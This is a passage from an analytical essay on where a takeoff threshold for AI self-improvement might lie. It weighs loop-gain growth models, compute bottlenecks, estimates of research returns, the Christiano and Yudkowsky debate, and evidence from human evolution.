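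This reasoning leaves out the case in which the fast von Neumann builds something better than itself, and its successor does the same, but each gain is smaller than the last. The loop gain would then still be below one past Yudkowsky's upper bound, and ability would keep rising only with further contributions from outside the loop, such as new chip factories.

The lower bound is harder to place. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any model of the world, so a process that designs a human-level mind doesn't have to be intelligent. But natural selection needed an enormous amount of search. Yudkowsky cites an estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, and the real number could be far higher if life on most planets never becomes intelligent. Human engineers examine far fewer designs but choose them much better. By 2013, neither the AI algorithms of the day nor some sixty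 years of human work on AI had started an explosion.

An AI could search more efficiently than natural selection while being much less intelligent than a computer scientist. It might make poorer improvements than people do but many more of them, and it could use each one immediately to search for the next. Evolution had no such loop, since *Homo erectus* did not help choose the mutations that led to *Homo sapiens*. Chalmers also accepts that the process could in principle start below the human level, though he thinks it isn't obvious that any less intelligent system has the required capacity.

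To estimate the odds of this, Yudkowsky describes a frontier that a new system crosses if no earlier system was at least as intelligent and searched at least as many designs. No crossing has yet set off an explosion. He therefore gives the next one much less than a 50% chance, citing Laplace's rule of succession, by which the chance of a success after *n* straight failures is 1/(*n* + 2). After 100 crossings without an explosion, the chance for the next would be about 1%, and the chance that at least one of the next 100 starts an explosion would be about 50%. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but it shows that the risk over decades can be substantial even after a long run of failures.

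Yudkowsky also describes a mechanism that would put the threshold near human ability. He suggests that mice trying to modify mice could hardly do better than chance. If designing minds requires a minimum level of intelligence in this way, an AI would add almost nothing to its own improvement until it could do computer science, and human researchers would have to bring it to that point. The loop gain would stay close to zero up to roughly the level of a competent computer scientist and might then rise steeply. This answers Walsh better than the crossover does, because it concerns the returns themselves and gives a reason why they should change near the human level.

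Yudkowsky only claims that the evidence leaves room for this. His median guess is somewhere between an improved genetic algorithm and the fast parallel von Neumann, and he says it rests mostly on ignorance. The extreme form of the mouse theory already looks wrong, since AI systems now help write the code of new AI systems even though they can't do everything a computer scientist does. A steep rise close to research parity is still possible.

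### Self-reference as the condition

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose replacing the level of ability with a condition on how a system works. They begin with von Neumann's theory of machines that build machines. Von Neumann thought there was a critical size below which a machine could build only simpler machines, and above which the process could "become explosive". He connected this size with self-reproduction. His self-reproducing machine has a part that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a part that copies blueprints, a controller, and a blueprint of all three.

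A quine is a computer program that prints its own text, using a stored template and an instruction to fill the template in with itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes this trick. It guarantees that for any computable rule *f* that turns one program into another, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. Suppose *f* turns any program *p* into one that simulates *p* for a fixed number of steps, scores the result, and modifies *p* to raise the score. Then *e* does all of this to itself and outputs a new program. If each new program can do the same, the process repeats.

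Zhang and colleagues define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate its own operations, and they conjecture that a system needs it to keep improving itself without human help. Kleene's theorem shows that suitable programs exist, but not that their changes are improvements, and the paper includes a proof that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. As evidence that current language models fall short, Zhang and colleagues note that Self-Refine, a method by which a model criticizes and revises its own answers, stops helping after a few rounds. Models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often get worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by rewriting its own code, but it relies on benchmarks and criteria that people supply.

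It's hard to say where this would put the threshold relative to human ability. A program that prints its own source code (a quine) can be one line long, so bare self-reference lies far below human ability, while complete introspection may lie far above it, because people can't simulate their own brains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no single number measures the complexity of a language model. The conjecture may also require more than an explosion needs. People lack this kind of introspection, yet they have improved AI for decades by studying and testing the systems they built. An AI that builds successors could do the same, using benchmarks and experiments to correct its mistakes. The conjecture fits a closed system that has to improve entirely from within, but a research laboratory can also learn from experiments.

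### What would reject the far-above answer

If the threshold is far above human level, the loop gain must still be well below one when a system is about as good at AI research as its makers, so each improvement should lead to a much smaller one. To test this, researchers could have such a system build a successor with a fixed budget of computing power and no human contribution. The successor would then build another on the same budget. Researchers would measure each improvement by how long humans alone would have needed to make it. If the first three improvements were worth twelve, fourteen and seventeen months of human progress, the threshold would not be far above human level. If they were worth twelve, six and three months, the result would support a threshold far above human level, at least for that budget.

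The fixed budget and the exclusion of people are both essential because, without them, progress with a loop gain of only 0.9 could look just like a takeoff to an outside observer. At that gain, a steady supply of human ideas keeps progress going indefinitely at ten times its old pace, and growing investment in chips can make it accelerate.

Researchers can run the same experiment on weaker systems before AI reaches parity. If the gain rose from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 across successive models still short of parity, it would be hard to argue that the threshold lies far above parity. If the gain levelled off at 0.3, that view would be much more plausible. Evidence that AI contributes more than half of its own improvement would not settle the question, since this happens once the gain passes 0.5.

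## Growth models and the conditions for a threshold

Economists who model AI research break the loop gain into two quantities, the share of research that AI does and the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. Both can in principle be measured. Combining them in a model determines whether there is a takeoff threshold and, if so, where it is.

### A minimal model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how little computing power it needs to reach a given performance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure it by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure *A* rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

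Let *H* be human research labour, *a* the automation share and *R* the total research effort per year. AI labour grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In suitable units, the model is:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^c

R = A^a × H^(1−a)

The exponent *c* measures how much extra effort adds to progress. If *c* is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. Duplicated work among researchers lowers *c* below 1. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0, a fixed team improves software by the same percentage every year. If *b* is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

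Putting the second equation into the first and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

(dA/dt)/A = A^(ac−b) × H^(c(1−a))

With *H* fixed, this rate rises with *A* only if *ac* > *b*, which means *a* > *b*/*c*. The ratio *c*/*b* is the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, so the threshold is an automation share of 1/*r*. A 1% improvement in software adds *a*% to research effort, which eventually raises software by another *ar*%, so the loop gain is *ar*.

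The last column of this table applies if *c* is 1 and software is improving threefold a year when AI takes over all the research.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Threshold share (1/*r*) | What follows full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Growth heads for infinity after 1.8 years |
| 1.25 | 80% | Growth heads for infinity after 4.6 years |
| 0.8 | None | Growth slows, and ten years bring a gain of about 200-fold |

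A 200-fold gain is still a great deal of progress, though tripling every year for ten years would have produced a 59,000-fold gain. Software below the threshold keeps improving for as long as anyone works on it, but the effect of any single improvement on later ones fades.

This toy model assumes constant exponents, which nobody expects to stay constant for long, but two recent, richer models give the same condition. Cunningham and colleagues model AI development as a network of feedback loops. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products, and progress accelerates without outside help if the sum exceeds one. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. In the notation above, software's direct effect on its own progress contributes 1 − *b* and the loop through AI labour contributes *ac*, so *ac* must again exceed *b*. Their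 tentative calibration puts today's loop below that point.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. This ratio is the loop gain, which equals *ac*/*b* in the toy model. He concludes that the transition need not occur at any particular level of capability. Human labour doesn't appear in the condition for the transition, so hiring more researchers speeds up progress without moving the threshold.

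Burtsev also shows that an industry can pass the threshold while every laboratory in it is below. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 units of further improvement there and, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs, 0.5 units at the other. Each laboratory on its own has a loop gain of 0.6, but the pair has a gain of 1.1.

None of this links the threshold to human ability. Depending on *r*, the threshold could be at an automation share of 20% or 80%, or there could be no threshold. Walsh's premise that nothing ties the human level to a tipping point holds so far.

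### When the remaining human work holds up the rest

The formula for *R* assumes that plentiful AI labour makes up for scarce human labour. At *a* = 0.9, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises total research effort about 250,000-fold, although people still do a tenth of the work. That is hard to believe if their tenth includes something essential, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Suppose instead that every piece of research has to pass through all the tasks in turn, so that the time each task takes adds to the total:

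1/R = a/A + (1−a)/H

*R* now never exceeds *H*/(1 − *a*), however large *A* becomes. The limit is twice the human-only effort at an automation share of 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an online essay, uses the same arithmetic when it compares automating half of all AI research tasks to doubling the staff, and automating 90% to a tenfold increase. Thorstad's example of a process that can speed up only nine-tenths of its steps matches the 90% case.

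Once research effort reaches its limit, the growth rate of software falls as *A* rises, for any positive *b* and however high *r* is. The limit disappears only when *a* reaches 100%. Then *R* equals *A*, and growth accelerates if *r* is above one. The takeoff threshold is therefore at research parity.

Walsh asked why the tipping point should be anywhere near human-level ability. One reason is that human labour is the input that doesn't grow along with the software. As long as some necessary task needs people, the number of people limits everything else, and that limit disappears once machines can do the last such task. The tipping point can therefore be near human level even if human ability is an accident of evolution. This argument also requires the loop gain, *r*, to be above one, a condition missing from the argument that machines must outdo their designers.

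The link to human ability is somewhat loose, though, because an AI doesn't have to do the last task as well as a person if enough copies of it can together do more of the task than the available people can. If each copy is a tenth as productive as a human researcher at choosing experiments but the laboratory can run a million copies, human labour is no longer the limit. This applies only to tasks where quantity can replace quality, and scientific judgement may not be one of them. The human limit therefore disappears at research parity at the latest, and may disappear somewhat earlier.

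Acceleration can also begin before the last task is automated, because the automated share of the work rises as software improves. If each doubling of *A* cuts the remaining human share by some factor, it raises the limit on research effort by the same factor. With *r* at 1.25, growth accelerates as long as each doubling cuts the human share by a factor of at least 1.74, such as from 20% to 11.5%. With *r* at 2, a factor of 1.41 is enough. A takeoff could then be well under way at 90% automation, but it would end if the last 5% of the work proved too hard to automate.

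### Scarce computing power

AI research also needs chips for experiments. If experiments are as hard to replace as human labour is in the second formula, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort in the same way, even when AI does all the work. Research parity then changes little, because the supply of chips still limits progress. The threshold either moves to the point where AI can also expand that supply or does not exist. Since people still do many of the tasks involved in building chip factories, the same argument could place a later threshold at the point where AI matches people in that industry, but this threshold would not depend on skill at AI research.

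Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens after the invention of an AI that can fully replace human researchers, while the supply of chips stays fixed. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Translated into the letters used here, their conditions for an explosion are:

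- If σ is above one, *r* must exceed one, as if chips didn't matter.
- If σ is exactly one, *r* multiplied by the weight of cognitive labour in research must exceed one. With *r* at 1.25 and a weight of two-thirds the product is 0.83, so there is no explosion.
- If σ is below one, *b* must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative *b* fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. Their model's results therefore depend almost entirely on whether σ is above or below one.

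Whitfill and Wu estimate σ using data up to 2024 on OpenAI (starting in 2016), DeepMind (2014), Anthropic (2022) and DeepSeek (2023). Over these years the price of computing power fell steeply compared with researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. The estimate is 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used 2.58% more computing power per employee. That would make computing power and thought good substitutes and remove the bottleneck.

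The result reverses if progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the latest models. As those models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. In this case, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

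Neither estimate deserves much weight. Each uses only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second calculation, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, as a control and, divided by three, as part of the outcome. They acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate avoids that problem, but it ignores the growing size of the models on which researchers have to test their ideas.

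An automated laboratory might also find ways to reduce its need for computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests several, including more efficient experiments, better extrapolation from small experiments to large ones, and algorithmic progress that requires no experiments. A single such gain is not enough to remove the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that learns to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many, but the conditions for an explosion do not change. The laboratory would have to keep shrinking its experiments for as long as the acceleration lasted.

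*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* guesses that full automation would multiply the workforce developing AI by about 100, but expects a shortage of chips to prevent that workforce from testing all its ideas. It cites an estimate that staff make up only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them would free little money for chips. The essay admits that both numbers are rough. Cunningham and colleagues add that training data could also become a bottleneck, and that AI revenue could relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data.

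### Estimates of the returns to research

If computing power is not a bottleneck, a threshold exists only if *r* is above one, and published estimates fall on both sides of that value. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) examines software for chess, computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and two kinds of mathematical problem. Its estimate for chess, which has the best data, is 0.825, and at that value even complete automation would not make progress accelerate. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, summarises the same line of work as finding an *r* of about 1.25 across several domains. It uses that figure as its default, which puts the threshold at 80% automation.

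*GATE* derives a value for *b* from these returns and puts the uncertainty at about an order of magnitude. If that range is centred on the default and *c* stays fixed, *r* could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4. The threshold could then be at any automation share from 25% upwards, or there could be no threshold at all.

Estimates of *r* have several known sources of error, which push in different directions. The quickest method is to divide the growth rate of the output by that of the research input, and *Estimating Idea Production* warns that for chess this probably gives a figure that is much too high. Estimates may also be too high because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes, computing power and software improved together in the years from which the estimates come, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on more chips.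 On the other hand, existing estimates for AI count only how efficiently software trains. A full measure would also count how efficiently it runs, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Estimates also depend on whose labour is counted, since a narrow definition of the field misses people in neighbouring fields whose work drives progress, and a broad one includes people whose work doesn't.

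With *r* this uncertain, the models can say what a threshold would depend on but can't yet establish that one exists.

### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the toy model, any acceleration that sustains itself ends in a vertical asymptote, a date at which *A* becomes infinite. In Bostrom's model of an explosion, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Such a model can be useful for the period before the asymptote even if the infinity isn't taken literally. But the asymptote puts nearly all the growth in the last few days, which makes the threshold look abrupt.

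*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends largely on the choice of equation. If d*A*/d*t* equals *A* log *A*, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord considers this equation a narrow case. More importantly, he says, such equations treat feedback as instantaneous, whereas an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute anything. He calls the time this takes the generation time. Any given period then contains only a finite number of generations, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote however large the gains are.

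The exception is a generation time that shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Halving it each generation is enough, as in Chalmers's example of machines that double in speed. But if successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓, … years, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to have a finite sum while *A* grows without bound. The size of each gain hardly matters. If the generation times shrink fast enough, even gains that dwindle as 1, ½, ⅓, … produce an asymptote. Otherwise, no gain is large enough to produce one. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, since some steps, such as the main phase of training, take months.

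Growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote then becomes the normal case. It can still be dramatic: if software improved by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would improve about 310-fold in a year. In Burtsev's model, the delay limits the speed of growth. At a loop gain of 1.5 and a generation time of six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5² = 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers and chips the laboratory adds.

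Ord's most plausible scenario begins with steady exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Once people no longer slow down any step, the generation time settles at the machines' minimum and growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it approaches some ceiling. In this scenario, progress accelerates as research nears full automation even if AI improves by the same percentage in every generation. This is a second reason to expect acceleration near research parity, and it doesn't depend on *r* in the same way. But the acceleration is temporary, and an explosion in the stronger sense would require more.

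### The case that there is no threshold

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, both expect the arrival of powerful AI to look like earlier technological change, with many small improvements and no special moment. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute from a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. Christiano argues that when many people want something, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. He therefore expects AI that helps a little with improving AI, then AI that is mediocre at it, before any AI that is great at it. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This prediction is more about smooth growth than slow growth, and he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

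Yudkowsky replies that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. A nuclear pile behaves very differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999, however gradually the pile changes. This is mathematically correct. At a gain of 0.999, one unit of improvement leads to a total of 1,000 units, while at 1.001 the total grows without limit.

How soon the difference shows depends on the generation time. At a gain of 1.001, each generation is 0.1% larger than the last, so doubling in size takes 693 generations. In Fermi's pile, which doubled every two minutes at a gain of 1.0006, a generation took about a tenth of a second. If a generation of AI takes six months, 693 generations take almost 350 years. At that pace, a gain just above one would have almost no noticeable effect. The effect depends on how far above one the gain rises and how quickly. Yudkowsky says it could rise far above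 one very quickly, perhaps in days, but that is a further claim about AI, which the example of the pile does not support.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, raises a different doubt about the comparison. Neutrons can escape or be absorbed, but discoveries don't decay, so he suggests that any AI which can consistently improve itself is already "critical" in some sense. In the growth models, however, ideas get harder to find, which has the same effect as losing neutrons. So an AI can keep improving itself and still be below the threshold, if each improvement is a smaller percentage than the last.

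Alexander sides with Christiano on Yudkowsky's broader claim. Progress would jump only if there were a gap between AI that helps a little with research and AI that can do all of it, and Alexander doubts there is one. In some laboratories, he notes, interns do much of the work while a professor solves the hardest problems, so a mind can be capable of two-thirds of a research project without being capable of all of it. He seems right that intermediate systems can exist. But when human work is hard to replace, AI that does two-thirds of the research only triples its speed, and most of the speed-up still comes as the last tasks are automated. Research could therefore accelerate sharply even if AI's ability rises continuously.

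Davidson treats the takeoff as a period of time. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an account of his earlier model, he measures it from the date when AI could do 20% of AI research to the date when it could do 100%. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100, he gives a probability of about 10% that this takes less than a year, 30% that it takes less than three and 70% that it takes less than ten. On this view, the acceleration is spread over most of the range of automation, so there is no need to explain why the threshold sits at one level of ability.

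Thorstad denies a threshold on more sceptical grounds, arguing that returns to research diminish in nearly every field. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. AI researchers might be better at fishing, but the remaining fish would be just as hard to catch. Walsh also lists diminishing returns among his arguments.

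But the models already include diminishing returns, which *b* measures, and every condition above assumes that *b* is positive unless it says otherwise. The question is whether each improvement adds enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty, and Thorstad's own example suggests that it sometimes could. He points out that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed about eighteen times the effort to sustain Moore's law. That is a little over four doublings of effort. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled between 21 and 22 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, and with an *r* of five the threshold would be at an automation share of 20%.

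This figure is for hardware and comes from the simple division of growth rates, which tends to overestimate *r*, so it doesn't establish that AI software has an *r* of five. It does show that research productivity can fall steeply while returns are well above one, so evidence of such falls can't by itself establish that no threshold exists.

Thorstad has a stronger argument that rapid growth won't last. He disputes the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require high returns to continue through many rounds of improvement. He cites a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. The model fitted the growth of its time, but growth later slowed. Chips also face physical limits, since transistors are already only about ten atoms across and circuits can take only so much energy before they overheat.

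Limits of this kind determine where an explosion ends, not where it begins. Burtsev's model puts today's capability at 0 and the limit of the current approach to AI at 1, and for illustration sets the difficulty of progress at capability *x* to 2/(1 − *x*). If the strength of the feedback were a constant 5, the loop would stay above the threshold until *x* reached 0.6. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence at 0.5, so with these invented numbers the loop would fade soon after the human level, which might then be closer to the end of the acceleration than to its start.

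There is a threshold, where the loop gain passes 1, unless *r* is too low or some other input stays scarce. A weaker form of Christiano's view is consistent with this, in which the gain passes 1 slowly and nobody notices at the time.

### Telling a kink from a smooth curve

The pace of progress alone is a poor guide to whether the loop has passed the threshold. Suppose *r* is 1.25, *c* is 1, and software is improving threefold a year with a fixed number of researchers. A year later, the rate is about 2.93-fold if the automation share is 78%, just under the threshold, and about 3.07-fold if it is 82%, just over. No existing measure of AI ability could detect the difference, and if the number of researchers were growing, progress would be accelerating in both cases. Burtsev therefore argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has passed the threshold.

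Ord adds that even a correct measurement of a gain above one applies only to the range of ability where it was measured. The gain could later fall or rise. He suggests also looking at how the gain has been changing and how much further generation times can fall. He would require leading companies to report their generation times.

The automation share offers a better test, because the two formulas for research effort predict very different curves. Suppose that AI could supply a thousand times as much labour as the human researchers do. Total research effort, as a multiple of what people would achieve alone, would then be:

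| Automation share | If AI labour can replace human labour | If every task holds up the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 2 |
| 90% | 500 | 10 |
| 99% | 930 | 91 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Going from 90% to full automation only doubles research effort in the first case but multiplies it a hundredfold in the second. A laboratory that had automated half of its research, weighted by importance, could already tell which column was closer to the truth by comparing the speed of its projects with and without AI. A speed-up of about two despite abundant AI labour would point to a kink near research parity. A much larger speed-up would favour a smooth curve and a threshold, if there is one, well short of parity.

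An experiment that tests computing power separately would be more informative than further regressions on wages. A company could double one research team's AI researchers without adding chips for experiments, double another team's chips without adding AI researchers, and compare their results. If only the extra chips helped, full automation would bring no lasting acceleration until the supply of chips could grow with it. If extra AI researchers kept helping at two, four and eight times the original number, a shortage of chips would not prevent a threshold at parity.

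Both tests require other inputs to stay fixed, but every leading company is currently adding chips. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* proposes comparing the pace of improvement with the growth of research spending, which can be done without fixing inputs. If progress holds steady while spending grows exponentially, a takeoff has not begun. Progress that sped up while spending stayed flat would be much harder to explain without a takeoff.

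## Evidence from human evolution and culture

As far as anyone knows, general intelligence has risen to the human level only once, over a few million years of primate evolution. Growth models don't determine where a takeoff threshold lies, so both sides of the dispute have looked to this case for evidence. Some think a small change in brain design had enormous effects. Others think culture produced those effects, and that the takeoff that people now expect from AI began thousands of years ago.

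### The least intelligent species that could start a civilization

Walsh treats the human level as an accident, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that it is partly predictable. Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they fill this niche because they got there first (quoted on organism.earth). The main reason to believe this, which the quoted sentence omits, is that culture changes much faster than genes.

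The blog Technically Exists (2018) gives that reason. If a less intelligent species could have founded a civilization, it would have reached our present stage long before evolution produced minds like ours. People in a young civilization therefore have roughly the minimum intelligence needed to found one.

Culture has changed much faster than genes can spread. In a population of *N*, a gene that raises fitness by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread to everyone. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage would take 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years, whereas humans went from the first farms to the moon in about 12,000.

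The idea is older than Bostrom's book. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, an essay online by late 2012, credits it to the writer Gwern. In his version, people find civilization's problems hard because a species that could solve them easily would probably have founded civilization earlier.

If the argument works, the species that builds AI is just above the intelligence threshold for civilization, and its place on Walsh's spectrum is less of an accident than he supposes. But the takeoff threshold is near the same level only if a machine needs about as much ability to make AI research accelerate as a species needs to start a civilization. Otherwise, humans could be barely intelligent enough to start a civilization while the takeoff threshold was far above or below their level.

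Technically Exists concludes instead that intelligence far above ours is probably possible, since the minimum intelligence needed for civilization is unlikely to be the maximum that physics allows. This argument is relevant to how far an intelligence explosion could go, but much less to where it would start.

### Farming and the climate

The argument assumes that people founded civilizations soon after they became able to, and the history of farming casts doubt on this. At least ten populations took up farming without contact with one another. People in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, where modern humans had lived for some 40,000 years, were growing wheat, barley and lentils by about 10,000 BCE. People in central Mexico began growing maize, beans and squash between 9000 and 7000 BCE, although the sea had cut the Americas off from Asia around 11,000 BCE. It's hard to believe that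 so many isolated populations evolved the necessary intelligence within a few thousand years of one another. The archaeologist Peter Bellwood offers the simpler explanation that the end of the last ice age brought stable growing seasons to many regions at once.

*How minimal is our intelligence?* similarly concludes that the timing of the first cities depended mainly on climate and available species. A city needs food that keeps through bad years, which favours grain, and the Fertile Crescent had an unusual variety of grains because three land masses meet there. Farmers were storing grain in crude stone pits by 9500 BCE, and by 6000 BCE they had buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years.

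Climate probably explains when farming began, but this weakens the least-intelligent-species argument less than it seems to. If people could have farmed throughout the last glacial period and only the climate stopped them, they waited about 100,000 years. That is 1.4% of the roughly seven million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. If intelligence rose steadily over those seven million years, people today exceed the minimum needed for farming by only 1.4% of the total gain.

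There was also a warm period from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, when nobody seems to have farmed. Perhaps people were not yet clever enough. *How minimal is our intelligence?* suggests another cause. Until a gene that appeared about 80,000 years ago let people make a fatty acid that the brain needs, they had to get it from fish, which tied them to the lakes and rivers of central Africa. Even if anatomically modern humans could have farmed from their first appearance some 200,000 years ago, our margin above the minimum intelligence needed to farm is under 3%. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that intelligence rose at a steady rate, since a few late changes in the brain may have added far more than earlier changes that took as long.

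A more serious problem is that civilization needs more than intelligence. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* points out that baboon groups can reach a couple of hundred, while chimpanzee and bonobo groups rarely exceed a hundred. It attributes this to smarter primates being better at cheating, which smaller groups help to contain. If so, our ancestors may have been clever enough for cities long before they were cooperative enough. The argument shows only that humans are close to the minimum in whichever requirement they met last. If that was cooperation, we can infer little from the argument about how intelligent a founder of civilization has to be, and even less about machines.

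### The chimpanzee comparison

The case for linking the two thresholds starts from the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that both brains have the same major parts and that humans have no extra module for engineering. Human brains are three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring. These changes accumulated gradually, yet humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees have not. The supplement takes this as evidence of at least one threshold effect in intelligence.

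People needed no further change of that kind to do AI research. As Yudkowsky puts it, they program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. Whatever made farming possible seems also to have made computer science possible, once enough knowledge had built up. This is good evidence that humans need about the same level of ability to found a civilization as to do AI research, but it doesn't show that the loop gain passes one at that level.

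For evidence on the size of the improvements, Yudkowsky looks at whether better brains became harder for natural selection to produce. By his dates, *Homo erectus* appeared 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo sapiens* appeared 1.8 million years after that. He concedes that the choice of fossils is arbitrary, but he also gets the impression from brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat shapes that progress was steady or accelerated somewhat. If returns had fallen steeply, he argues, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader. Instead, one species dominates through intelligence, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species dominates the rest through far better poison.

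The energy demands of brains support the same conclusion. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, brains would have shrunk to save energy. Instead they grew about fourfold, so better brain algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can lead people to spend more on lighting because the same money buys more light.

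Genetics also limits how far returns could have fallen. A mutation with advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of spreading through the population. At an advantage of 3%, that is 6%. Brain evolution would almost have stopped if the advantage were a thousand times smaller. The probability would be 0.006%, and the mutation would take about 22 million years to spread, three times as long as humans and chimpanzees have been separate. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions. For example, if mates strongly prefer whoever seems slightly cleverer, a small gain in ability brings a large gain in fitness. Selection on intelligence also probably intensified, which could explain the apparent acceleration without any increase in returns.

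This evidence, which comes from a planet where intelligence did evolve, counts against the idea that minds suddenly become harder to improve near the human level, but it does little to explain why a takeoff should begin there. If improvement was about equally difficult from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, human ability is not a special point on the difficulty curve. Natural selection also acted on brains from outside, so the fossil record contains no self-improvement feedback loop whose gain anyone could measure.

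### Would engineers face the same curve?

The steps that were easy for natural selection may not be easy for AI developers. Yudkowsky expects the whole path to be easier for engineers because they can plan. For example, engineers routinely make freely rotating wheels, which natural selection almost never produces because half a wheel is no use to an animal. But he describes human intelligence as the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, and he would still be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years for the first part and less than two million for the second.

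AI has not passed through anything like the stages of human evolution, although that comparison assumes it does. AI systems can write code, but the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that their long-term memory may still be worse than that of early hominids. AI models have also grown by a much larger factor than the one that separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That 1,200-fold growth took four years and equals about five successive fourfold increases, none of which set off an intelligence explosion. The supplement acknowledges that nobody knows whether AI needs another fourfold increase or an entirely new design.

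Similar anatomy is also a poor guide to how much design work separates two minds. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) questions the argument that AI should quickly cross the gap between the slowest and the cleverest people because their brains are almost identical. Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may need only an afternoon's repair, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. Someone building a first car that moves at two miles an hour may be two centuries from a rocket car. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation among people, slower minds may likewise be imperfect copies of a good design.

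The objection does not apply directly to chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee is not a damaged human. Natural selection had to find the changes that separate the two species, and it did so within seven million years. But a change that looks minor under a microscope can still take a very long search to find, so the time natural selection needed is better evidence of how hard the changes were to find than the resemblance between the brains.

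### What natural selection favoured

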